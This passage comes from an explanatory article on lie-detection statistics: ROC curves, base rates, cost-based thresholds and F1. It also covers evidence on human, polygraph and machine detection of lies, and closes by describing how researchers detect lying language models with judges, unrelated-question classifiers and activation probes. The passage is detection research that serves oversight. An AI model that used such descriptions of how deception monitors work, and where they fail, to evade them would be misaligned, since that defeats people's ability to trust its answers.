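3. Subtracting gives: recall of *F* − recall of *G* ≥ *k* × (false positive rate of *F* − false positive rate of *G*).
4. The right-hand side is zero or more, because *F* uses the whole budget and *G* cannot exceed it. So *G* never has the higher recall.

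In the bell-curve model, the likelihood ratio rises with the score, so a threshold on the score is also a threshold on the likelihood ratio. No other rule that uses the same score can get above the ROC curve. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, proves the lemma for rules that may also flag speakers at random, so adding randomness doesn't help either.

Not every detector's score has this property. Suppose that rehearsed liars are unusually calm, unrehearsed liars are unusually nervous, and honest speakers are in between. A threshold on nervousness catches only the nervous liars, while a likelihood-ratio rule would flag both extremes. *Decision Making with Machine Learning and ROC Curves* (2019) explains that the ROC curve of the likelihood-ratio rule lies on or above that of every other rule. A detector with a lower curve does not make full use of its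 evidence, so its developer may be able to improve it without collecting more evidence.

Researchers who test AI lie detectors also often start from a fixed false positive rate, such as 1%, and how they turn it into a threshold can affect their results. Cooney and colleagues rebuilt a probe that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had published in 2025, but could reproduce its reported performance only by copying an apparent discrepancy between the paper and its code. The detector judged a reply by its average score over all tokens (words or parts of words), but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of single-token scores. Single-token scores usually vary more than averages do, so this threshold can be quite different from one based on average scores. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that small changes, such as reading a different layer of the model, could change recall a great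 deal.

### Does a higher threshold always make a flag more reliable?

Raising the threshold never increases recall. It usually increases precision, because the statements that are no longer flagged were the least suspicious of those flagged, and they tend to include a higher share of honest statements than the ones that remain. In the bell-curve model, raising the threshold always increases precision.

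Precision can also fall as the threshold rises. Suppose the four highest scores in a test are 95 for an honest statement, 90 and 85 for two lies, and 80 for another honest statement. A threshold of 75 flags all four, for a precision of 50%. Raising it to 82 removes the second honest statement and increases precision to 67%. But raising it to 87 leaves one lie and one honest statement, which returns precision to 50%, and raising it to 92 leaves only an honest statement, which reduces precision to zero.

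In a small test this may be chance. It can also be a real property of the detector, for example if the most extreme scores come mainly from honest people with severe anxiety. The ROC curve then has a dent, which the curve of a likelihood-ratio rule never has. An operator can bridge the dent by picking one threshold on each side of it and choosing between them at random for each statement. Davis and Goadrich (2006), in *The Relationship Between Precision-Recall and ROC Curves*, warn that the operator should pick these thresholds on separate data. Otherwise the thresholds will be fitted to the test data, which biases the results.

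### When lies are rare

Precision can be calculated from the base rate *b*, the recall or true positive rate (TPR) and the false positive rate (FPR). Flagged lies make up a share *b*·TPR of all statements, and false accusations make up (1 − *b*)·FPR, so

precision = *b*·TPR / (*b*·TPR + (1 − *b*)·FPR)

This is Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability on new evidence, with the flag as the evidence. It is easier to use with odds. The odds of a lie before the flag are *b*:(1 − *b*), and a flag multiplies them by TPR/FPR. At the model's threshold of 1.645, the detector is about 12.8 times as likely to flag a lie as to flag an honest statement. If 10% of statements are lies, a flag raises the odds of a lie from 1:9 to about 1.4:1. If 0.1% are lies, a flag raises the odds from 1:999 to only about 1:78.

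This is how precision changes in the model as lies become rarer:

| Base rate | Precision at threshold 1 | Precision at threshold 1.645 | Precision at threshold 2.326 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 84% | 93% | 97% |
| 10% | 37% | 59% | 81% |
| 1% | 5% | 11% | 27% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.6% |

Every row describes the same detector, with the same recall at each threshold and an AUROC of 0.92. At a threshold of 1.645, 93% of its flags are correct when a developer tests it on equal numbers of lies and honest statements, but nearly 99% are false when an employer uses it on staff who lie in one answer out of 1,000.

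Detectors that report a probability instead of a flag need the same correction. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows how to convert a probability that is correct at one base rate into the correct probability at another, provided that lies and honest statements each look the same in both settings. Suppose a detector trained on equal numbers of lies and honest statements reports a 90% probability that a statement is a lie. The evidence then favours a lie by 9 to 1. If only 1% of statements are lies, the odds of a lie start at 1 to 99, and the evidence raises them to 9 to 99, a probability of about 8%.

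Raising the threshold can restore precision, but it lowers recall. At a base rate of 0.1%, the model's threshold has to rise to about 4.2 before half of the flags are correct, and the detector then catches only about 1.5% of lies. Some detectors can't reach a useful precision at any threshold. In the example with silent speakers, no observation is more than three times as common among liars as among honest speakers. At a base rate of 1%, the odds that a flagged speaker is lying are therefore at most 3 to 99, so precision cannot exceed 3%.

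An operator may want to know how low the false positive rate must be to reach a target precision. Solving the formula for FPR gives

FPR = TPR × *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − precision)/precision.

For a detector that catches 80% of lies, the highest false positive rates allowed are:

| Base rate | For 50% precision | For 90% precision | For 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.9% | 0.99% | 0.090% |
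| 1% | 0.81% | 0.090% | 0.0082% |
| 0.1% | 0.080% | 0.0089% | 0.00081% |

To keep precision the same at a given recall, the false positive rate has to fall roughly tenfold when the base rate falls tenfold. At 80% recall, the detector in the model has a false positive rate of about 12%, which is too high for even the easiest target in the table. To reach 90% precision at that recall and a base rate of 1%, the average lie would have to score about four standard deviations above the average honest statement instead of two, giving an AUROC of 0.997.

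### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall as the threshold changes. Unlike the ROC curve, it depends on the base rate. At a recall of 64%, the model's precision is 59% if 10% of statements are lies, but only 11% if 1% are.

Davis and Goadrich prove that a detector's ROC and precision-recall curves contain the same information for a given dataset. Each point on one curve corresponds to one point on the other, except where recall is zero. Davis and Goadrich also prove that if one detector's ROC curve is better than another's everywhere, its precision-recall curve is too.

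When two detectors' ROC curves cross, the detector with the larger area under its ROC curve (AUROC) can have the smaller area under its precision-recall curve. Davis and Goadrich give an example with 20 positive cases, which here would be lies, and 2,000 negative ones. The first detector has an AUROC of 0.813 and the second 0.875, but the areas under their precision-recall curves are 0.514 and 0.038. The first detector ranks over half of the positive cases near the top, while the second ranks many negative cases above the positive ones. An investigator with time to follow up only a few flags should prefer the first.

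A straight line between two measured points on a precision-recall curve can overstate the precision available between them, although on an ROC curve a straight line gives the right answer. Suppose that one threshold catches 5 of the 20 lies with 5 false accusations, for a precision of 50%, and a lower one catches 10 with 30, for a precision of 25%. Randomly mixing the two thresholds so as to catch 7 lies would produce about 15 false accusations, for a precision of 32%. The straight line on the precision-recall curve would give 40%.

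*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (McDermott, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) disputes the common claim among machine-learning researchers that the area under the precision-recall curve is the better measure whenever positive cases are rare. When a developer corrects one mistake, where a lie was ranked just below an honest statement, AUROC rises by the same amount wherever the mistake was in the ranking. The area under the precision-recall curve rises more if the mistake was near the top, which is useful if false accusations are the main concern. If missed lies are worse, the lies with the lowest scores matter most, and the precision-recall area gives those the least weight, however rare lies are.

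McDermott and colleagues also found that optimising for precision-recall area can favour one group of people over another. They simulated two groups, with base rates of 5% and 1%, and repeatedly chose whichever change to the ranking most improved the overall precision-recall area. The ranking improved mainly for the 5% group, and in the more realistic version of the simulation it got worse for the 1% group. When they chose changes by AUROC, the ranking improved for both groups together. A lie detector tuned for precision-recall area might therefore become less accurate for people who seldom lie.

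*Resolving power* (2023) also points out that the measured precision-recall curve can be far from the true one if the test is small and contains few positive cases. So the curve is hardest to measure when lies are rare, which is also when it is most informative.

### Ten spies among 10,000 employees

The US National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003) applied this arithmetic to security screening. The summary of the study imagines 10,000 government employees, 10 of them spies, who all take a polygraph test with an AUROC of 0.90. The committee behind the study considered this better than real polygraph tests could be expected to achieve. It calculated the results at two thresholds:

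| | Spies flagged | Loyal employees flagged | Spies missed | Loyal employees cleared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive threshold | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | 8,392 |
| Strict threshold | 2 | 39 | 8 | 9,951 |

At the sensitive threshold, the test flags 1,606 people, including about 200 loyal employees for every spy, so its precision is 0.5%. The strict threshold flags only 41 people and raises precision to 5%, but it clears eight of the ten spies. The strict test classifies over 99.5% of employees correctly, but clearing everybody without a test would be right for 99.9%.

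These figures closely match a bell-curve model in which the average spy scores 1.8 standard deviations above the average loyal employee. Other thresholds would give results in between or more extreme, but none would give a short list that contained most of the spies. The committee concluded that this choice was unacceptable for screening staff at US Department of Energy laboratories. It added that agencies reporting very few failed tests must be missing most of the people who were lying.

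The National Research Council compared this with medical screening, which also uses imperfect tests. Doctors seldom screen for conditions as rare as spying, and when they do, either the screening test is much more accurate than a polygraph or they have a better test for the people it flags. The first test raises the base rate for the second. After the sensitive polygraph test, the odds that a flagged employee is a spy are 1 to 200. A second test that caught 90% of spies and flagged 1% of loyal employees would multiply these odds by 90, raising the probability to about 31%. This works only if the second test doesn't repeat the mistakes of the first, and the Council's committee knew of no suitable second test for spies. It recommended using a failed polygraph, if at all, only as a reason to investigate further and never as grounds for action against an employee.

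### Choosing a threshold from the costs

An ROC curve shows which combinations of recall and false positive rate the detector can achieve. To choose one, the operator has to decide how bad a missed lie is compared with a false accusation.

Let *M* be the cost of missing a lie and *A* the cost of a false accusation, and count correct decisions as costing nothing. If the evidence gives a statement a probability *p* of being a lie, passing it costs *p*·*M* on average and flagging it costs (1 − *p*)·*A*. Flagging is cheaper if *p*·*M* is greater than (1 − *p*)·*A*, which is the same as

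*p* > *A*/(*A* + *M*).

If a miss is as bad as a false accusation, the operator should flag statements that are more likely than not to be lies. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation, the operator should flag any statement with more than a 10% chance of being a lie. If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a miss, the threshold rises to 90%.

The corresponding cutoff for the likelihood ratio follows from Bayes' theorem. The odds *p*/(1 − *p*) equal the likelihood ratio times *b*/(1 − *b*), and flagging is cheaper when these odds exceed *A*/*M*. So the operator should flag a statement if

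likelihood ratio > (1 − *b*)/*b* × *A*/*M*.

This is a likelihood-ratio rule like the one in the Neyman-Pearson lemma, but its cutoff depends on the base rate of lies and the harm from each kind of error rather than on a limit on false positives. The cutoff rises when lies become rarer or false accusations become more harmful.

The formula can also be used in reverse, to find how bad a miss must be, relative to a false accusation, to justify a given threshold. In the bell-curve model with 10% lies, a threshold of 1 is right if a miss is nine times as bad as a false accusation, and a threshold of 1.645 is right if a miss is about 2.5 times as bad. A threshold of 2.326, which gives a 1% false positive rate, is right only if a false accusation is about 1.6 times as bad as a miss. An operator who chooses a 1% rate because other people use it is making that judgement without examining it.

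The spy example shows how much depends on these costs. Moving from the strict threshold to the sensitive one catches six more spies and flags 1,559 more loyal employees, or about 260 for each spy. The sensitive threshold is therefore better than the strict one only if missing a spy is more than about 260 times as bad as flagging a loyal employee. Similar comparisons can be made with clearing everybody and with flagging everybody:

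| How many times worse a missed spy is than a flagged loyal employee | Best of the four policies |
|---|---|
| Less than about 20 | Clear everybody without a test |
| About 20 to 260 | Use the strict threshold |
| About 260 to 4,200 | Use the sensitive threshold |
| More than about 4,200 | Treat everybody as a suspect |

Agencies that used the same test could reasonably choose different policies, because flagging a loyal employee might mean a week of extra checks at one agency and the end of a career at another. The National Research Council noted that some of these consequences can't be estimated in numbers and that the choice depends partly on the values involved.

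Low precision is sometimes acceptable. In an example from the textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions*, only one case in a million is positive, but the gain from catching it is 1,000,000 and the loss from a false alarm is only 100. The cutoff for the likelihood ratio is therefore about 100. A case just above the cutoff has only about one chance in 10,000 of being positive, yet it is still worth flagging. A court could not treat defendants this way, but an agency might accept such low precision if a flag only led to a second look at a file.

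The right threshold may also differ from one statement to the next. Elkan considers a bank that must approve or refuse card payments. Refusing an honest customer costs $20 in annoyance, and refusing a fraudster is worth $20 because it may prevent further fraud. Approving a fraudulent payment loses the whole amount, while approving an honest one earns 2% of the payment. The bank should therefore refuse a $1,000 payment if the probability of fraud is above about 4%, but a $20 payment only if it is above about 34%. Similarly, an insurer might investigate a large claim on weaker signs of lying than it would require for a small one.

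With payments like these, correct decisions have costs and benefits too. The general formula replaces *A* with the cost of flagging an honest statement minus the cost of passing one, and *M* with the cost of passing a lie minus the cost of flagging one. Elkan warns that it is easy to measure these costs from inconsistent starting points. A widely used set of loan data assigns a bank a cost of 1 for turning away a good customer, as lost profit, and 0 for turning away a bad one. But refusing the loan leaves the bank with the same amount of money either way. If the bank counts the lost profit as a cost, it should also count the profit it makes by approving a good customer.

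Operators can also prioritise the most harmful lies when they build the detector. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026), a study of activation probes for deception, recommends that an organisation define the threats that worry it most and build probes for those. The organisation would get higher precision on those kinds of deception but miss more of the other kinds.

### What an F-score assumes

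Researchers who don't want to put numbers on the costs often choose the threshold that gives the highest F1 score. This is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 equals 2L / (2L + A + M), where L is the number of flagged lies, A is the number of false accusations and M is the number of missed lies. Honest statements that pass don't appear in the formula. Choosing a threshold by F1 does not treat false accusations and missed lies equally, even though each one adds one to the denominator.

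*Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that when a detector reports accurate probabilities, the threshold that maximizes F1 is half of the highest F1 score the detector can achieve. If the best possible F1 is 0.6, the operator should flag every statement with a probability of lying above 30%. This threshold therefore depends on how good the detector is and on the other statements in the batch, whereas a cost-based probability threshold depends only on the costs. In the paper's example, the operator should flag a case with a probability of 10% if that is the highest probability in its batch, but not if the case is in a large batch where all the others have a probability of 50%.

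F1 can never exceed 1, so this threshold is never above 50%. By the cost formula, the threshold should be above 50% if a false accusation is worse than a missed lie. F1 is therefore a poor way to choose a threshold for courts and employers who believe false accusations are worse.

Accuracy and balanced accuracy come with their own assumptions about costs. For the bell-curve model, this table shows how many times worse than a false accusation a missed lie would have to be to justify choosing the threshold by each measure:

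| Measure that the threshold maximises | With 10% lies | With 1% lies |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 1 | 1 |
| F1 | 2.3 | 5.2 |
| Balanced accuracy | 9 | 99 |

Accuracy always treats a missed lie and a false accusation as equally bad, so when lies are rare, the most accurate detector flags almost nothing. With 1% lies, the most accurate threshold in the model is 3.3, which catches fewer than 10% of them. Balanced accuracy gives missed lies more weight as lies become rarer. F1 does too, with the weight rising from 2.3 to 5.2 in the table, even though each missed lie is no more harmful than before.

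Lipton and colleagues prove that when a detector cannot tell lies from honest statements at all, flagging every statement maximises the expected F1, however rare lies are. They note that their results extend to a more general version of F1 with an adjustable weight for recall. Adjusting the weight changes how the score trades recall against precision, but the threshold that maximises the score still depends on the detector's performance as well as on the weight.

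## How well do people, polygraphs and machines detect human lies?

People who try to spot lies by watching or listening to a stranger do little better than chance. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006), a meta-analysis, combined the results of 206 documents. In the experiments, 24,483 people judged on the spot, without training or equipment, whether statements made by 4,435 others were lies. Usually half the statements were lies, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges were right about 54% of the time.

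Human judges recognised 61% of the honest statements but only about 47% of the lies, so their recall was about 47% and their false positive rate 39%. In the bell-curve model used earlier, the average lie scored two standard deviations above the average honest statement. Bond and DePaulo estimate that for human judges the distance is only 0.24 standard deviations, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.57. If one statement in ten were a lie, only about 12% of the statements these judges called lies would be lies, compared with 10% if they picked statements at random.

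People who watched a silent video were the least accurate, at 50.5%, compared with 53% for those who only heard the speaker and 54% for those who both saw and heard the speaker. Even people who only read a transcript were more accurate than those who watched a silent video. Bond and DePaulo explain this by arguing that people expect liars to look tormented, although most liars feel little guilt, and an honest speaker who fears being disbelieved can look tormented too. Police officers, court judges, psychiatrists and other professionals who often meet liars were no more accurate than other people who judged the same statements. People who had seen the speaker before were 56% accurate, compared with 52% for those who had not.

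A few people might still be gifted at detecting lies. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that the psychologists O'Sullivan and Ekman found a minority of psychotherapists who quickly recognised lies about feelings, and police officers who readily recognised lies about crimes. Bond and DePaulo disagree, partly because short tests make some ordinary judges look gifted. If 1,000 people each guess whether ten statements are true, around 55 will get at least eight right. In the meta-analysis, too, the unusually high and low results came mostly from studies with few judgments, while the larger studies clustered near the average.

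### Truth bias

The judges called about 56% of statements honest, although only half were. Psychologists call this tendency truth bias. It works like a high threshold, making judges suspect fewer lies without changing how well they can tell lies from honest statements. Bond and DePaulo found that in studies where judges caught more lies, they also tended to accuse honest speakers more often, so most of the differences between studies came from how suspicious the judges were rather than how skilled.

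The communication researcher Timothy Levine explains truth bias with his truth-default theory. The theory holds that people are normally honest and that listeners normally believe them without considering whether each statement might be a lie (Markowitz and Levine, 2026, *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*). Believing by default saves effort and usually leads to true beliefs. If 10% of statements are lies, a listener who believes everything is right 90% of the time, while the average judge in Bond and DePaulo's data would be right only about 60% of the time.

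Bond and DePaulo suspect that experiments understate truth bias because they make judges consider whether someone is lying, which people seldom do in daily life. As another explanation for the bias, they suggest that people hesitate to accuse others of lying because they see other people's lies as a serious moral failing, though they excuse their own as harmless. Judges who were talking to the speaker called 65% of statements honest, compared with 56% for judges who watched the speaker talk to somebody else. This fits a reluctance to call someone a liar to their face, although passive belief could also explain it.

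### How strong are the cues?

People might detect lies badly because they look for the wrong signs, or because there are few signs to find. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011), a set of meta-analyses, compared these explanations and found that people strongly associate lying with an impression of incompetence (a correlation of 0.59).

In 2003, DePaulo and colleagues reviewed research on 158 possible cues to deception, such as eye contact and smiling. Hartwig and Bond (2014) report in *Lie Detection from Multiple Cues* that most of these cues had no connection with lying, and the rest were generally only weakly related to it. In *Lessons From Pinocchio*, Luke (2019) used simulations to show that small studies and the selective publication of positive results could have greatly inflated many of the estimates of these relationships. A small study can usually detect a weak cue only if chance makes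 the cue look stronger than it is, so if journals publish mainly the studies that found something, the published average will be too high.

Several weak cues may work better together than alone. Hartwig and Bond combined 144 samples, totaling 26,866 statements, in which researchers had used two or more cues to predict which statements were lies. The average study used about ten cues, but studies that used more did not do significantly better. One reason may be that most of the predictive power came from the strongest cue, which had a correlation of 0.43 with lying on its own, compared with 0.52 for all the cues in a study together.

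These correlations are too high, because the researchers chose the best combination of cues for statements they already knew to be true or false. Hartwig and Bond corrected for this with a formula and estimated that the same combinations would classify 68% of new statements correctly. People reach only 54%, which suggests that they miss some of the available information. However, the statistical method needs many labelled lies and honest statements from similar situations, which a person meeting a stranger does not have.

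### The polygraph

A polygraph examiner asks several kinds of question and compares the bodily reactions that the machine records, such as changes in pulse and sweating.

In a comparison question test about a theft, the examiner might ask "Did you take the money from the safe?" and a vaguer question, such as "Have you ever taken something that wasn't yours?" In theory, the thief will react more strongly to the question about the safe. An innocent person should react more strongly to the vaguer one, because he is sure he didn't commit the theft but may be unsure whether he has ever taken anything else. A concealed information test is designed to detect recognition instead. The examiner names several sums of money, and only someone who knows how much was in the safe should react differently to the right one.

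None of these reactions is specific to lying. Fear, surprise and mental effort can all make the heart beat faster and the skin sweat. An innocent suspect knows that the question about the safe is the one that could send him to prison, so he may react to it as strongly as the thief does. The National Research Council notes that if this happens often, more innocent people will fail polygraphs in real investigations than in laboratories, where little depends on the result. Higher stakes might also make the guilty react more strongly, which would make them easier to detect. The Council found too little evidence to decide between these possibilities.

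In its review, the Council found 52 sets of laboratory data that met its standards, covering 3,099 polygraph examinations. The median AUROC was 0.86, and the middle half of the values were between 0.81 and 0.91. So polygraph readings contain information about lying, but results varied widely. At thresholds with a false positive rate of about 10%, recall ranged from 43% in one study to 100% in another. The median study had only 48 participants, who were mostly students, military trainees and other volunteers with no experience of polygraphs. Concealed information tests did slightly better than comparison question tests (0.88 against 0.85), but the difference could have been due to chance. Newer studies did not report higher accuracy than older ones.

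Only seven studies of real criminal cases met even the Council's minimal standards. Their median AUROC was 0.89, about the same as in the laboratory. But researchers who study real cases often rely on confessions to establish who was lying, which can make the polygraph look more accurate than it is. If the police interrogate only the suspects who fail the test, some of the guilty ones will confess, and the study will count their results as correct. A guilty suspect who passes won't be interrogated and won't confess, so the study may never count the mistake. Examiners also usually know something about the case beforehand, and their expectations can influence how they conduct the test.

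For these reasons, the Council concluded that values between 0.81 and 0.91 probably overstate the polygraph's accuracy, even in investigations of a specific crime. Undark's *Polygraphs Aren’t Very Accurate. Are There Better Options?* adds that the Council rated the research as low quality. The article also gives a less favourable estimate, which the psychologist Ben Denkinger attributes to his colleague William Iacono. On this estimate, polygraph tests identify 75% of guilty people but clear only 57% of truthful ones, a balanced accuracy of 66%.

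Denkinger and Iacono also looked at 56 people who took a polygraph test during an interrogation, made a false confession and were later exonerated. In the 36 cases where the examiner reached a definite verdict, only eight of these innocent suspects had passed. The cases show how a failed test can contribute to a wrongful conviction. They don't show how often polygraphs are wrong in general, because an innocent suspect who passes is less likely to go to prison and need exonerating. US police may also tell suspects that they failed when they did not.

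The laboratory figures apply even less to screening, where an employer tests staff or applicants without suspecting a particular crime. The examiner has to ask general questions, such as whether the person has had unauthorised contact with foreigners. These are similar to the vague comparison questions, so it is harder to tell a guilty reaction from an innocent one. Employees may also be unsure what counts as a violation, so they may not know whether "no" would be a lie. In most studies, about half the people tested were guilty, but hardly any are in screening, which affects both what examiners expect and the precision of their accusations.

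### Eyes, brains and faces

Newer devices look for signs of lying in the eyes or the brain. Eye trackers can measure how a person's gaze moves and how far the pupils widen. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measures changes in blood oxygen that indicate where the brain is more active. Researchers can compare these measurements when volunteers lie and when they tell the truth. But if the signal comes from the effort of inventing an answer, an honest person who struggles to remember something may produce it too. Markowitz and Levine describe the results of eye tracking, fMRI and other technical methods as often mixed or modest.

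Other systems analyse video, combining facial movements with the speaker's voice and sometimes with physical measurements. *Multimodal Behavioral Sensors for Lie Detection* reports that such combinations have improved detection in specific settings, but that it is often unclear what their output means. That makes their use hard to justify in a criminal investigation.

A method that works on one set of videos may also fail on the next. The psychologist Leanne ten Brinke and her colleagues studied emotional appeals by people who might be murderers. A combination of four signs (a raised eyebrow, a smile, fewer words and more tentative language such as "maybe") predicted who was truthful with 90% accuracy. UBC Magazine's *Why spotting a liar can be harder than you think* reports that the signs no longer worked when ten Brinke tested them on new cases.

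### Text classifiers

Researchers have tested automatic lie detectors most extensively on written or transcribed statements. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of 3,653 classifiers from 25 years of this work. Most of the classifiers had learned from statements labelled as truthful or deceptive. The average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a test in which half of the statements are lies. When 90% of the statements belonged to one category, the average accuracy was about 84%, which is lower than the 90% that always choosing the larger category would have given.

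More advanced technology has made little difference. Language models trained specifically to detect lies were 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical models. Large language models, which researchers mostly just asked for a verdict, were 1.2 points less accurate than the simple models.

In many of the tests, the researchers could not be sure which statements were lies. Only about 12% of the reports used statements that the researchers could fully verify, for example because the speaker was describing a video that they had also seen. More often, researchers told participants to lie or be honest and trusted them to do so. In about a quarter of the reports, they inferred who was lying from weaker evidence, such as a court's verdict or the opinion of human raters. If a court convicts an honest defendant, a classifier trained on the verdict learns to label his honest testimony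 as a lie.

A classifier can also score well by learning to detect something other than lying. A quarter of the reports used a well-known collection of genuine and fake hotel reviews. The genuine reviews came from TripAdvisor, but researchers hired people through an online marketplace for small tasks to write the fake ones. A classifier could therefore score well by distinguishing hotel guests from hired writers, which would not help it recognise a guest who lies.

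This may be one reason why classifiers do worse on unfamiliar data. Loconte and colleagues found that accuracy fell by 4.7 points on average when researchers tested a classifier on a different dataset, and researchers had tested only 24% of classifiers this way. In some earlier studies, accuracy fell to chance when a classifier trained on lies about opinions was tested on lies about intentions. The estimates of how each factor affects accuracy are rough, however. For the datasets with the least reliable labels, the same analysis predicts an accuracy of 13%, far below chance. Loconte and colleagues warn that most of the data came from online sources, and that they could not separate the effect of those sources from the effect of the labels.

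### Language models as judges

*The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments* (Markowitz and Levine, 2025) describes 12 studies of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 Google model with no special training in lie detection. The researchers gave it recordings of people and asked whether they were lying, sometimes telling it to answer as a particular kind of person. Its highest accuracy was 57.7%, on statements about friends, and it called 72% of those statements honest. When it judged students accused of cheating in a game, it called more than three-quarters of them liars.

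Higley (2025), in *Can AI tell when someone's lying?*, reports that the model in one of the studies recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the honest statements, for a balanced accuracy of about 53%. It caught most of the lies because it labelled most statements as lies, whether or not they were. A model with this bias is least accurate when most people are honest. In interviews with a realistic share of lies, it was right only 15.9% of the time, while people are right over 70% of the time on the same kind of interview.

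Markowitz and Levine (2026) tested two newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, and two older ones, GPT-4o and Llama 3. The models judged 700 statements from five collections, including hotel reviews, court testimony and interviews about cheating. In each test, the researchers gave the model the principles of one of seven theories of deception, and in half of the tests they added passages from the theory's main publications. Accuracy across 39,200 judgments was 54.6%, almost exactly the human average, and the added passages made no difference.

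The choice of theory had a much larger effect on how suspicious the models were. With truth-default theory they called 88% of statements honest. With the verifiability approach, which says that honest people give details that others could check, they called only 32% honest. But accuracy stayed between 51% and 59% for all seven theories. So most of what the theories changed was the models' threshold. (Levine, whose own theory was among the seven, took no part in preparing the theories' materials or calculating the results.)

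These results may not hold for stronger models or better instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was more accurate than the other three models, and none of the four received examples of statements labelled as lies or truths. Markowitz and Levine also mention a 2025 study by Miah and colleagues in which language models reached nearly 80% accuracy on court testimony but were only slightly better than chance on hotel reviews and opinions about friends. Labelled examples improved the models' results in that study.

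### Is there a ceiling?

To compare these methods, we can convert the main results to the same two measures, assuming bell curves with equal spread:

| Method | Best balanced accuracy | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided people | 55% | 0.57 |
| Four language models, 2026 | 55% | 0.56 |
| Combined behavioural cues | 68% | 0.74 |
| Text classifiers | 74% | 0.82 |
| Polygraph in the laboratory | 78% | 0.86 |

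The methods were tested on different lies, so the table does not rank them fairly. Still, none of the averages is near 90%, and researchers disagree about why.

Loconte and colleagues argue that detecting lies from words has an accuracy ceiling of 70–75%. They cite their own average of 74.4% and the roughly 70% reached by trained people who score statements for signs such as the amount of detail. Such different methods probably arrive at similar results because the statements contain limited information about whether they are true.

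However, these figures are averages and don't show the highest accuracy possible. A balanced accuracy of 74.4% means the total variation distance is at least 0.49 in a typical dataset, but it doesn't set an upper limit on that distance. The methods could also have similar results because they share problems such as unreliable labels.

High stakes do not seem to make lies much easier to detect. Critics of laboratory research argue that they should, because a student who lies for an experiment risks nothing, whereas a murderer who lies to the police may feel fear or guilt that shows in his face or voice. Hartwig and Bond, who call this the leakage hypothesis, found little support for it. The cues had a correlation of 0.55 with lying in the 16 samples where speakers had strong reasons to be believed, mostly because they were covering up a crime, and 0.54 in samples with no special motivation.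 Lies told with strong emotion were not significantly easier to detect either. A likely reason is that an innocent suspect in a police interview is also under pressure. Bond and DePaulo found that people who were keen to be believed looked more deceptive whether or not they were lying.

Some evidence supports the critics. In 20 studies that deliberately varied how much speakers wanted to be believed, judges were slightly better at recognising the lies of the motivated speakers. The National Research Council also cites two meta-analyses in which polygraphs were more accurate with motivated people, though it considers both too limited for a firm conclusion. 16 samples are also too few to rule out a modest effect. But nothing in these results suggests that higher stakes would raise accuracy from 54% to 90%.

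The evidence for better questioning is stronger. One approach makes it harder to keep up an invented story, for example by asking for the events in reverse order. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 71% accuracy with this approach, compared with 56% for standard interviews. They caution that researchers have often tested such methods on small samples and on the same data they used to develop them, so 71% may be too high. Hartwig and Bond found that lies in interviews were no easier to detect than lies in monologues, but they had too few samples to separate skilful interviews from ordinary ones.

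An interviewer can also use evidence. Suppose the police have a recording of a suspect entering a shop, and they ask where he was that afternoon before they mention the recording. An innocent customer has no reason to leave out the shop. A thief who doesn't know about the recording may say he was at home, and the police can then prove his statement false without having to notice anything about his face or voice.

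Most people who discover a lie seem to do so through information they get later. Bond and DePaulo cite a 2002 study in which people described how they had found out about a lie. They rarely mentioned the liar's behaviour at the time. The discovery had usually taken days, weeks or months and involved physical evidence or other people. Under truth-default theory, evidence and confessions are likewise the two best ways to detect a lie. The experiments behind the 54% figure excluded both, along with most information about the speaker's motives.

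Even if the cues are weak, the critics could be right that the experiments underestimate what an investigator could do. The 54% figure is the accuracy of people who have to decide immediately from a stranger's words and manner. Bond and DePaulo doubt that anyone will reach 90% under those conditions, but they suggest that judges with information about motives and outside evidence might one day reach it.

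## How well do detectors of AI lies perform in tests?

Language models can detect another model's lies with a balanced accuracy above 0.95, mainly because they can read the reasoning the liar wrote before answering. When they judge whether people are lying, they are right only about 55% of the time. Detectors that use a model's activations have been near-perfect in some tests but no better than chance in others, usually because the lies differed from the ones they were trained on.

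### How the four detectors work

Cooney and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute compared a judge, a classifier that uses unrelated questions, and two activation probes.

Their judge was GPT-5.5 Pro, an OpenAI model that wasn't among those tested. It first used the speaker's reasoning, any contradictions and the knowledge expected of a similar model to work out what the speaker seemed to believe. It then checked whether the reply asserted something that conflicted with this belief. The researchers instructed it not to count honest errors or evasive answers as lies. They chose its threshold, a grade of 8 out of 10, by judgement rather than by tuning on examples.

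The unrelated-questions classifier comes from Pacchiardi, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *How to Catch an AI Liar*. It works as follows:

1. After a suspect statement, the researchers ask the model a yes-or-no question and record the likelier answer.
2. They reset the conversation to the suspect statement and ask the next question, so that the answers cannot influence each other. They do this for 48 questions.
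3. They feed the answers into a logistic regression, a formula that gives each answer a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability of lying.

Some of the questions are about lying ("Does it sometimes feel good to lie?"), some are about simple facts ("Is Venezuela located in Asia?"), and some have no right answer, such as a request to pick randomly between yes and no. Pacchiardi and colleagues set the weights using about 1,800 lies and honest answers from GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI chat model. Cooney and colleagues trained a separate classifier for each model and used the probabilities of "yes" and "no" instead of the answers themselves.

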